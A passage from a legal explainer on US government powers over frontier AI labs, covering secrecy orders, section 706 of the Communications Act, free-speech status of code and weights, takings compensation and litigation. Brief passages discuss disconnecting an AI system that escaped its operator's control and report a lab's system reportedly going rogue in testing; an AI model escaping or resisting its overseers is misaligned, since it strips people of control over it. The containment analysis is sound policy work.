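The NSA learned this in the 1970s, when university researchers and small companies began working on codes and ciphers, which until then had mostly been government work.

In April 1978, the patent office placed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida had no classified contract, and the order threatened his freedom to discuss his research. His university protested, newspapers reported the story, and the government lifted the order in June.

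In the same month that Davida received his order, inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai received one for the Phasorphone, a cheap scrambler that kept radio and telephone conversations private. They had paid for the work themselves and hoped to sell the device to the public. They went to the press, and the NSA had the order lifted a few months later, according to the encyclopedia article *Invention Secrecy Act*. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, later treated the Davida order as a bureaucratic mistake and the Phasorphone order as an attempt to maintain a limit that private research had already passed.

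The cases helped persuade Congress to investigate. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, devoted almost sixty pages to public cryptography and found the secrecy system "heavily weighted against private inventors". In 1981 a group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers did send papers, but they were free to ignore the agency's advice, and academic cryptography kept growing. The government relied more on export controls to limit the spread of encryption.

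A secrecy order on an AI invention might not provoke the same outcry. Davida wanted to publish and Nicolai wanted customers for his invention, so both had reason to fight in public. A frontier lab that already hides its training methods might quietly accept an order, particularly a Type I order that still let the lab use the method and share it with American partners.

### Nuclear secrets and classified information

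The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 applies even without a patent application. It restricts "all data" about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material for them, or using such material to generate energy, unless the government has released it. The law makes no exception for privately produced information, so lawyers call such data "born secret". In 1979 the government used the law to get a court order temporarily blocking a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, though the writer said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never decided how far the law can restrict private ideas.

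A lab could fall under the Atomic Energy Act if its AI model produced a workable nuclear bomb design, but not for finding a better way to train language models, however dangerous the resulting model was. Congress could pass a law making some AI research "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created, but it hasn't.

The government can't use ordinary classification to keep a lab's own research secret. Classification rests mainly on presidential orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy* explains, and sets rules for the government's own secrets. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had it produced. A lab's own research meets none of these conditions. If the lab does the research under a Pentagon contract, however, the results may count as information produced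 for the government. Staff who work on such a contract also agree to follow the secrecy rules.

### Can the government use a patented AI method?

If a lab does receive a patent, the government can use the invention without the lab's permission. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the lab can't get a court to stop this use. It can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same rule protects contractors who use the invention for the government with its authorization or consent. The Pentagon could hire one lab to train a military model with another lab's patented algorithm and pay the patent owner later.

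Section 1498 permits the government to use a patented invention but doesn't require the owner to help. The government would get the method described in the patent, but not the source code, the weights or the researchers' knowledge of how to make it work at scale. It also couldn't rely on section 1498 to take an unpatented trade secret, because taking one raises separate questions about property and compensation. A lab that worries about government use therefore has another reason not to file for a patent.

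## Can the president take over communications networks and data centres?

The president can take over or shut down communications networks under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 if he proclaims a war or the threat of one. This power probably covers an internet provider's cables. It's much less clear that it covers a data centre that trains or runs AI models, and no court appears to have decided either question. Section 706 would be more useful for cutting off access to a model than for obtaining its weights.

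### What section 706 allows

The section, which the U.S. Code prints under the heading "War powers of President", has a different trigger for each power:

| Subsection | What the president can do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Make carriers, such as phone companies, give priority to messages he considers essential to defence | A war in which the United States is engaged |
| (b) | Use the armed forces to stop people from obstructing communications by force or threats | A war, and his judgment that the public interest requires it |
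| (c) | Close radio stations and some other transmitting devices, or let a government department use or control them | His proclamation of a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or another national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality |
| (d) | Do the same to facilities for wire communication | His proclamation of a war or a threat of war |

Data centres connect to the outside world mainly by fibre-optic cable, so a president who wanted to disconnect one would need the wire power in subsection (d), which an ordinary national emergency doesn't trigger. Such an emergency would let him close mobile phone masts, which would cut off people who use a chatbot on their phones but not an office with a fibre connection.

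A threat of war may be fairly easy to proclaim, because section 706 doesn't define the term. The wire power expires six months after the war or threat ends. Section 706 also lets Congress end it sooner by concurrent resolution, but the Supreme Court struck down this kind of legislative veto in *Chadha*.

Subsections (c) and (d) also let the president suspend or amend the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). He can make only amendments that the commission has the authority to make, so he couldn't use this power to write a licensing system for AI.

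If the government uses or controls a network, it must pay just compensation. The president works out the amount and asks Congress to appropriate the money. An owner who rejects the figure gets 75% of it and can sue for the rest, much like an inventor under the Invention Secrecy Act. This procedure covers only "use or control", so a company whose network the president merely closed would need another basis for a claim.

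A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of only $5,000, though general federal sentencing law can raise it. An individual who does so faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years if they intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

### The takeovers of the two world wars

The government took over the country's telephone system in 1918 under a separate law, a joint resolution Congress passed that July. It allowed the president to take possession of any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system for the rest of the war. President Wilson put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge of every telephone and telegraph system from midnight on 31 July. In his proclamation, which appears in the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), Wilson told owners, managers and employees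 to continue in the ordinary course of business and allowed the companies to keep paying regular dividends. The government returned the systems a year later.

South Dakota objected when phone companies began charging rates that Burleson had set without the state's approval. In *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the Supreme Court ruled against the state. It said that courts could not review a complaint about "a mere excess or abuse of discretion" in using a power that Congress had granted.

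In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, Matthew Conaty, a communications researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, reads the case as giving the president vast authority to define "war". But Congress had declared war in 1917 and passed the resolution specifically for a takeover of the wires, so the Court didn't have to decide whether a war existed. The Court also distinguished an abuse of power from a "want of power", or lack of it. An AI company that argued that its data centre wasn't a wire facility would be claiming a want of power, which a court could decide. The company would have much less chance of persuading a judge that the takeover was unnecessary, because section 706 leaves that decision to the president.

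When the United States entered the Second World War, the section covered radio but not wires. President Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations on 10 December 1941. Eight days later, the House committee recommended a similar power over wires, and Congress added it in January 1942. The Institute for Law & AI overlooks Roosevelt's order when it writes that the radio power has never been used.

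The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce argued that, with several thousand independent telephone companies, the military might need a particular line too quickly to negotiate a contract. The committee stressed that no agency planned to take over communications systems in general, and the big telephone networks stayed in private hands throughout the war. President Truman revoked the wartime orders in 1947.

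### Does the section cover the internet?

Most people who have written about section 706 think it could cover the internet, though some had political reasons to describe the power as broad.

In 2010, Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a cybersecurity bill that would have given the president emergency powers over critical networks. Critics called it an internet "kill switch". Supporters replied that the president already had one. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, made this argument in Route Fifty's *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934* (2010). The Senate committee handling the bill agreed that under section 706 the president could take over wire communications and "shut a network down". A Homeland Security official also cited the section in testimony that June. Lawfare describes this as a claim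 that the government could already direct internet providers in an emergency.

The sponsors had an interest in taking this view, because their bill looked modest next to a sweeping existing power. The trade group CCIA pointed out that the bill left section 706 untouched, so if the president already had a kill switch, a second one was at best redundant.

The sponsors amended the bill to require congressional approval for any emergency longer than 120 days, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011). Egypt's government then cut off the country's internet during the protests of January 2011. The three senators called the shutdown "totally wrong" and said its purpose was to limit criticism of the government (eWeek's *U.S. Senators Say Cyber-Security Bill Different From Egypt's Web 'Kill Switch'* (2011)). Congress never passed their bill.

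Two former heads of the FCC have since warned about the section. Tom Wheeler wrote in Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* that a president could use it against "those who operate the internet". Jessica Rosenworcel cited the Senate committee's view but noted that the section "has not been directly applied to the internet", according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*.

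On the narrow reading, Congress was thinking of telephones, telegraphs and cables in 1942, and a court should expect clearer language before letting a president shut down the internet. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, doesn't go that far, but he questions the assumption that the section gives the president such sweeping power. He links the president's power to the FCC's. If the FCC can impose net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic, the president may have gained wartime powers over the same companies.

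On that reasoning, the president's position weakened in January 2025, when the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals held that the FCC can't regulate internet access as a common-carrier service, the category that covers telephone calls. The ruling matters most for subsection (a), because only a "carrier" has to give priority to defence messages. It matters less for the wire power in subsection (d), which applies to "any facility or station". The 1941 committee specifically mentioned thousands of miles of wire that belonged to companies in other businesses.

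The broad reading seems to fit internet providers better, because the Act defines wire communication as sending "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection, which is what internet providers do.

### Does it cover AI companies?

The same definition includes the "instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" that are "incidental to such transmission", and gives receiving, forwarding and delivering messages as examples. Government lawyers would have to rely on this part of the definition to cover anything beyond the cables.

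The routers and switches that forward traffic in a cloud data centre probably count, and servers that deliver email might too. The accelerators that run an AI model are harder to include, because customers send data there for the accelerators to process, so the processing isn't incidental to the transmission.

The government has a slightly better argument about a model's online interface, because the interface receives users' questions and delivers answers. The lab could reply that the model is at one end of the conversation and doesn't carry it, just as a bank's trading floor isn't a wire facility merely because the bank takes orders by telephone. A court might accept that the section covers the servers handling incoming messages but not the model behind them.

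The government's case is weakest for a training cluster that provides no public service. The cluster's chips constantly exchange signals over cables, so it arguably fits the literal words of the definition. But that reading would also cover any office computer with a printer attached, which Congress is unlikely to have intended. If the major questions doctrine applied, it would also count against the government, because the 1942 amendment doesn't mention computing.

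#### The radio power

A president can use subsection (c) in any proclaimed national emergency. It covers some devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", and nearly all computers can emit them. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could conceivably use it to close or seize data centres running AI systems that can help with navigation, but thinks this is unlikely and that courts might not accept it.

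The section's history makes the argument look even weaker. The president can close a device that isn't a radio station only if it is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added that language in 1951 because an enemy might use American transmitters to navigate. The natural reading is that the device's radio signal must be useful for navigation. A server's stray emissions couldn't guide an aircraft from more than five miles away, so a server wouldn't qualify on that reading, even if it ran a model that could plan the aircraft's route.

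#### Priority for defence messages

Conaty worries about subsection (a) instead. He argues that in wartime a president could use its priority power to degrade online platforms he considers hostile, or to slow the data centres behind them. That would stretch the subsection somewhat, since it lets the president put essential messages first but gives him no express power to slow the rest. On a network with spare capacity, giving the Pentagon's traffic priority would make little difference to anyone else. Priority also wouldn't give the Pentagon any accelerators. To get those, it would need an order under the Defense Production Act.

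### Cutting off a model, or getting hold of it

Suppose the president proclaims a threat of war and closes the fibre links to a lab's data centre in Virginia. Customers who depend on that site lose access to the model. But the lab keeps its weights, and if the training data is already in the building, a training run can continue. The lab could also serve customers from other sites until the president closed their links too.

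A disconnection might be more useful for stopping a model from spreading, if it came quickly enough. The two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model take less than three minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American officials could stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It points out that a forced disconnection would have to reach many private companies, including internet exchanges and the owners of shared data centres, and could fail if officials missed a single path. It describes the legal authorities for a forced disconnection as "ill-suited, untested, or both".

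A rogue AI system might well justify a national emergency, but to use the wire power in section 706, the president would have to call it a threat of war. That would be more plausible if a foreign government had stolen the model than if an American company had lost control of it.

If a court accepted that the whole data centre was a wire facility, the president could order the removal of its "apparatus and equipment", which would include the drives that hold the weights. He could also let the Pentagon use the machines, and the Pentagon would argue that using a server includes running the software on it. The lab would answer that Congress had allowed the government to borrow communications equipment, not to copy the owner's secrets. Unlike the laws on seizing plants, section 706 lets the president act even if the company hasn't refused an order.

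The section doesn't let the president choose what researchers work on. Burleson only needed telephone staff to keep doing their usual jobs, and even then operators across New England went on strike in April 1919 and won higher pay. A lab's researchers would be much harder to replace than telephone operators, and the government would need them for work that nobody can fully specify in advance.

### Attempts to change the law

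Several members of Congress have tried and failed to narrow section 706 since 2020. U.S. Congress' *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020) would have repealed some of the president's war powers under section 706. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Unplug Internet 'Kill Switch'* explains that the bill's sponsors were mainly concerned about the power to control or close wire facilities.

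Representative Anna Eshoo proposed keeping the powers but making them harder to use. Her bill would have let the president act only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security, and only by the least restrictive means. The president would have had to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours, and the action would have been limited to 48 hours unless they agreed to extend it. The bill also required compensation for customers as well as providers (Rep. Eshoo's office, *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*). The compensation requirement would have filled the gap for companies whose networks the president closes but doesn't use.

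Other lawmakers want to give the government more power over AI. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had gone rogue during testing, they proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Officials using that power wouldn't need to persuade a court that a data centre counts as a communications facility.

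## What constitutional defences and compensation would a company have?

The Constitution would protect an AI company best against an order not to publish something or to change its public model's outputs, and much less against an order to supply a model it already sells. If Congress has authorized the government to take the company's property, a court usually won't stop it, and the company can only sue for payment afterwards. That payment could be far less than the company loses.

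### When is computer code speech?

The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software and counted posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a doctoral student. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both the program and his paper about it.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before publication. The court treated source code, the version of a program that people write and read, as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The rules let officials refuse a licence on vague national security grounds, set no deadline once a case reached the president,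 and didn't require officials to defend the final decision in court. A lab could make similar complaints about an is-informed letter. But *Bernstein* isn't binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it.

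A newer ruling gives code less protection. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed people in the state. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment covers code only when the use a law restricts involves communicating ideas. Whoever claims the protection has to show this. The judges rejected the comparison with music because a score can't perform a task by itself. They thought code was more like an aeronautical chart, which other courts have treated as a technical product even though it conveys information.

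In April, the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). That August, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers code.

### Are weights, answers and safety training speech?

A lab would have a strong claim for a research paper or for source code that explains a training method. Its claim for weights is weaker, because nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers, and most people who download weights just want to run the model. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a secret copy that the lab uses to serve customers looks almost purely functional.

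Published weights are a closer case, because researchers study them to learn how models work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs, the Second Circuit presumed that even machine-readable code can be speech between programmers. It still upheld the restriction, because the law targeted what the code did. A court could therefore accept that a lab's weights are speech and uphold a restriction on them.

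Courts have said little about whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who had killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. The company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But according to the Free Speech Center, she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output. The case settled in January 2026 without an appeals court ruling on the question.

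FIRE, a free-speech group, argued that Conway had departed from a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a language model's output isn't speech because it is produced by statistical methods, without human intent. An AI company may do better to rely on its users' right to receive information, because a judge can accept that right without deciding whether a model's output is speech. That argument helps against a ban on public access, but not against an order to sell to the Pentagon.

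For safety training, the most useful case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts but left the injunctions against the laws in place, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing which posts to include is expressive. She also wrote that when the government orders "the excluded to be included", it changes the content of the whole, in a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF.

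Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but was less sure about automated choices. In an excerpt from her opinion on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, she wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts that people have decided to remove carries out their choice. She thought the answer might be different for an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts they will like.

A lab that writes rules about what its model should refuse, and trains the model to follow them, is close to Barrett's first example, while a model's unplanned habits are closer to her second. McBrien's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) reads the majority as protecting only choices that enforce a platform's own content guidelines, which would still help a lab with written rules. But Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* points out that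 almost every justice expressed some scepticism about AI tools, so a lab couldn't be confident of winning.

### Does it matter what the order demands?

An order to sell an existing model is the hardest to fight on free-speech grounds. It wouldn't change the lab's public message, and few people would take filling a compulsory order as a sign that the lab agreed with the Pentagon. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold federal money from universities whose law schools didn't give military recruiters equal access. The Court reasoned that hosting recruiters didn't make the schools express anything. The lab would have a better case if officials had issued the order to punish it for criticizing them. Anthropic won on that argument in California.

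An order to stay silent is much more vulnerable to legal challenge if it covers research or opinions. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security. Officials trying to block a lab from releasing weights would try to avoid that precedent by arguing that they were restricting a dangerous tool rather than speech. That argument is reasonable for weights, but not for a paper about the model's flaws.

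*Moody* helps a lab most against an order to change what its model says, at least if the change affects the public version. If officials told a lab to make its chatbot defend the president's tariffs, for example, the lab could argue that they were replacing its editorial choices with their own, and a court would probably agree.

The First Amendment argument is weaker if the government wants changes only to its own copy, because that copy doesn't carry the lab's message to the public. It is weakest for software that selects a weapon's targets, because the Third Circuit would probably call that software functional. So in a dispute like Anthropic's, the First Amendment might protect the lab's refusal to write propaganda better than its refusal to help with autonomous weapons.

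The lab could also argue that making it write new code is compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to create software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and no court decided the compelled speech question.

### When does an order become a taking?

The Fifth Amendment requires due process, usually notice and a chance to respond, before the government deprives anyone of property. In an emergency, courts sometimes let officials act first and give the owner a hearing soon afterwards. A company that wins on due process may get only a better procedure, after which the government can make the same decision again.

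The same amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A taking is easiest to prove when the government takes physical possession. *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) concerned a coal mine that the government seized to avert a strike and held from May to October 1943. The company's managers kept running the mine as government agents, under an American flag and signs that read "United States Property". All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a taking. Letting an AI company's executives keep running it therefore wouldn't exempt the government from paying compensation if those executives had to follow its orders.

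The government usually doesn't have to compensate a company for regulating it, even if the regulation closes the business. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to stop work, to free miners and equipment for other metals. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) that this wasn't a taking that required compensation, because the government hadn't occupied or used the mines. An order to stop an AI training run would look similar.

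Customers who lose their supply to a government order also have little claim to compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's output, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation. A lab that lost its rented accelerators to a Pentagon order would have the same problem.

#### Copying a trade secret

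A lab could lose something of value if the government copied its weights, even though it would still have them. The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency use that data to assess competitors' products. The Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It reasoned that a secret's value lies in keeping others from using it, so the owner can lose that value even if the data is still useful to the owner.

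Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what it had promised. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed that the agency would keep trade secrets confidential, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. The Court found no taking in the period before, when the company had no such guarantee, or in the period after, when it knew how the agency could use the data.

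A lab that gives officials early access to a model should therefore get written limits on copying, use and disclosure. If it accepts terms that let the government share the model with contractors, it can hardly claim later that the sharing was a taking. The government might also argue that a lab gives up its secrets in return for permission to sell its model. The lab could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court said that selling raisins isn't a special benefit for which the government may demand property. Officials would answer that a frontier model is dangerous, as pesticides are, and that permission to sell a dangerous product is such a benefit.

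### How much would six months' use of a lab cost?

The closest precedent for compensating a company for a temporary takeover is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). In November 1942, the Army took over a family laundry in Omaha. It kept most of the 180 employees, with one of the owners as manager, and washed soldiers' clothes until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded it $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for damage beyond normal wear.

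The Supreme Court approved those awards but held 5–4 that the company might be owed more because it had lost the use of its going-concern value, the part of a business's worth that comes from things like customer loyalty and good management. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used the laundry's customer routes. The majority replied that compensation depends on the owner's loss, not the government's gain.

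Imagine a lab that investors value at $200 billion. It owns a data centre with 100,000 accelerators and earns $8 billion a year from customers. The government takes possession for 182 days, runs the model only for the Pentagon and pays the staff and power bills. In those six months, the lab would have earned $4 billion and spent $1.5 billion on running costs. At the earlier market price of $2.50 an accelerator-hour, its claim might look like this:

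| Part of the claim | Amount |
|---|---:|
| Rent for 437 million accelerator-hours | $1.09 billion |
| Earnings above that rent ($4 billion − $1.5 billion − $1.09 billion) | $1.41 billion |
| Damage beyond normal wear | $0.05 billion |
| Total | $2.55 billion |

This is about 1.3% of the firm's $200 billion price. Investors pay that much because they expect the lab to grow for years, but the government has taken it for only six months.

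But six months can be a very long time in AI. If customers switched to rivals and the lab was worth $150 billion when it got its data centre back, the owners would have lost $50 billion. Under *Kimball*, they probably couldn't recover most of that. The Court refused to base compensation on the difference between the property's value before and after the taking, and limited payment for the customer routes to the value of controlling them temporarily.

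The lab would also need solid evidence of its $1.41 billion. A court assumes that buildings and machines are worth something, but the owner of an intangible asset has to prove that a buyer would pay for it. A lab that spends more than it earns has no surplus to present as evidence, but it could still present its gross income, which the Court thought relevant even for a laundry that was losing money.

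If the business lost money while the government kept it open, the two sides would also argue about who should bear the loss. Pewee's mine lost $36,128.96 under government control. The lower court awarded only $2,241.26, most of it for wage increases that the government had accepted, and the Supreme Court upheld that award by five votes to four. Four justices in the majority thought the government should generally bear all the losses of a business it runs. The fifth, Stanley Reed, thought it should bear only the losses it caused. If a lab lost $600 million under government control and would have lost $500 million anyway, it could recover $600 million under the broader view and $100 million under Reed's. The smaller amount is the safer guess, because the majority needed Reed's vote.

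#### Why copied weights are harder to price

Rent is the wrong measure for weights if the government never gives up its copy. A permanent licence would be a better comparison, but labs rarely sell one for their best model, so there may be no market price. Other methods can give wildly different answers:

- Training cost. If the lab spent $1.5 billion on the model, that shows what it invested, but not what a copy is worth now.
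- Lost licence fees. If the Pentagon would have paid $200 million a year for 18 months, until a better model replaced this one, the lab has lost $300 million.
- Lost secrecy. If the copy reached a rival and cost the lab $10 billion in future profits, the loss might be close to that amount.

The second method seems fairest if the Pentagon keeps the copy secure and uses it only for its own work. But the lab might have to claim compensation before anyone knows whether the copy will leak. It also couldn't recover the model's value to a military at war, because *Kimball* rules out measuring compensation by the taker's gain.

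### Could the government keep the researchers?

If the government seized a lab, it couldn't force the researchers to keep working there. The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice let the state punish workers who took an advance on their wages and then left. An administration that made it a crime for an individual researcher to quit a seized lab would face the same objection.

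The amendment allows a military draft, but Congress let the power to draft people lapse in 1973. During the Second World War, President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law to conscript civilians into essential jobs, but Congress didn't pass one.

The Defense Production Act's exclusion of employment contracts gives staff limited protection. The government can still give the lab a rated order, and the lab can assign the work to a particular engineer. The engineer wouldn't have to do the work, but could lose their job for refusing.

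Staff who leave together take a bigger legal risk than those who leave one at a time. After the government seized the coal mines again in 1946, the miners' union defied a court order against a strike. The Supreme Court upheld contempt fines in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), partly because the miners counted as government employees during the seizure. The organizers of a walkout at a seized lab might face an injunction too, though a judge still couldn't order an individual researcher to invent something.

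Former staff couldn't lawfully take the weights or secret code. But California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so many could join a rival the next day and use their general skills. A lab's next model would depend on the people who had left, whereas the Army could run Kimball's laundry because soldiers' clothes needed much the same work as everyone else's.

### How quickly could a company get help?

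A company would normally sue in a federal district court to stop an order. Customers or cloud providers could also sue there if the order injured them. Some statutes require the case to be filed in a different court, which is why Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Choosing the wrong court can leave part of an order in force.

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, but even a fast injunction usually takes weeks. When Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March 2026, she also delayed her order for a week so the government could appeal, according to Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic*. The injunction could therefore take effect no sooner than 34 days after President Trump's ban. A lawsuit over code can take much longer. Defense Distributed first sued in July 2018 and spent years arguing about whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. The Third Circuit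 didn't rule on its free-speech claim until February 2026.

#### How much would judges defer?

Judges defer more to officials' predictions of danger than to their reading of a statute. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the training would harm whales, but held that the lower courts had given too little weight to what senior officers said they needed. A lab that asked for an injunction during a war would face similar testimony that the government needed its model.

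That deference has limits if the order doesn't match the danger it is meant to address. Judge Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). A lab's lawyers would look for a similar mismatch, because a judge can recognise one without second-guessing military judgments.

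#### When is payment the only remedy?

A court won't block a taking on Fifth Amendment grounds if a valid statute authorizes it for public use and the owner can sue for compensation later. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court threw out an injunction for this reason. The steel companies could stop Truman in 1952 because no statute authorized his seizure. An AI company would therefore challenge the government's statutory authority first, and add any free-speech claim it had.

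How the company gets paid depends on how the government takes the property. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dow* describes two methods. The government can go to court to condemn the property, as it did with Kimball's laundry, and the court then sets the price. Officials can also take possession without going to court, and the owner then has to sue for compensation, usually in the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. With the second method, the taking happens on the day officials enter, and that date could greatly affect compensation for a model that loses much of its value in a year.

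A company that wants both an injunction and compensation has to be careful about the order in which it sues, because the Court of Federal Claims can't hear a claim while the company has an earlier suit about the same facts pending in another court. The company must also bring its compensation claim within six years, so a long fight over an injunction could leave it too late to sue.

The company's arguments for an injunction and for compensation can also conflict. To win an injunction, it would argue that no law authorized the seizure, but the government owes compensation only for authorized takings. The Federal Circuit eased this problem in 2024 by letting landlords seek compensation for the federal government's pandemic ban on evictions, although the Supreme Court had found that the ban probably exceeded the powers of the agency that issued it. The landlords could sue because officials had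 acted within their normal duties and in good faith.

Payment can also be slow. Kimball got its laundry back in 1946, but in 1949 the Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence on the value of its customer routes. Pewee waited about eight years after the seizure for a final ruling on its $2,241.26.
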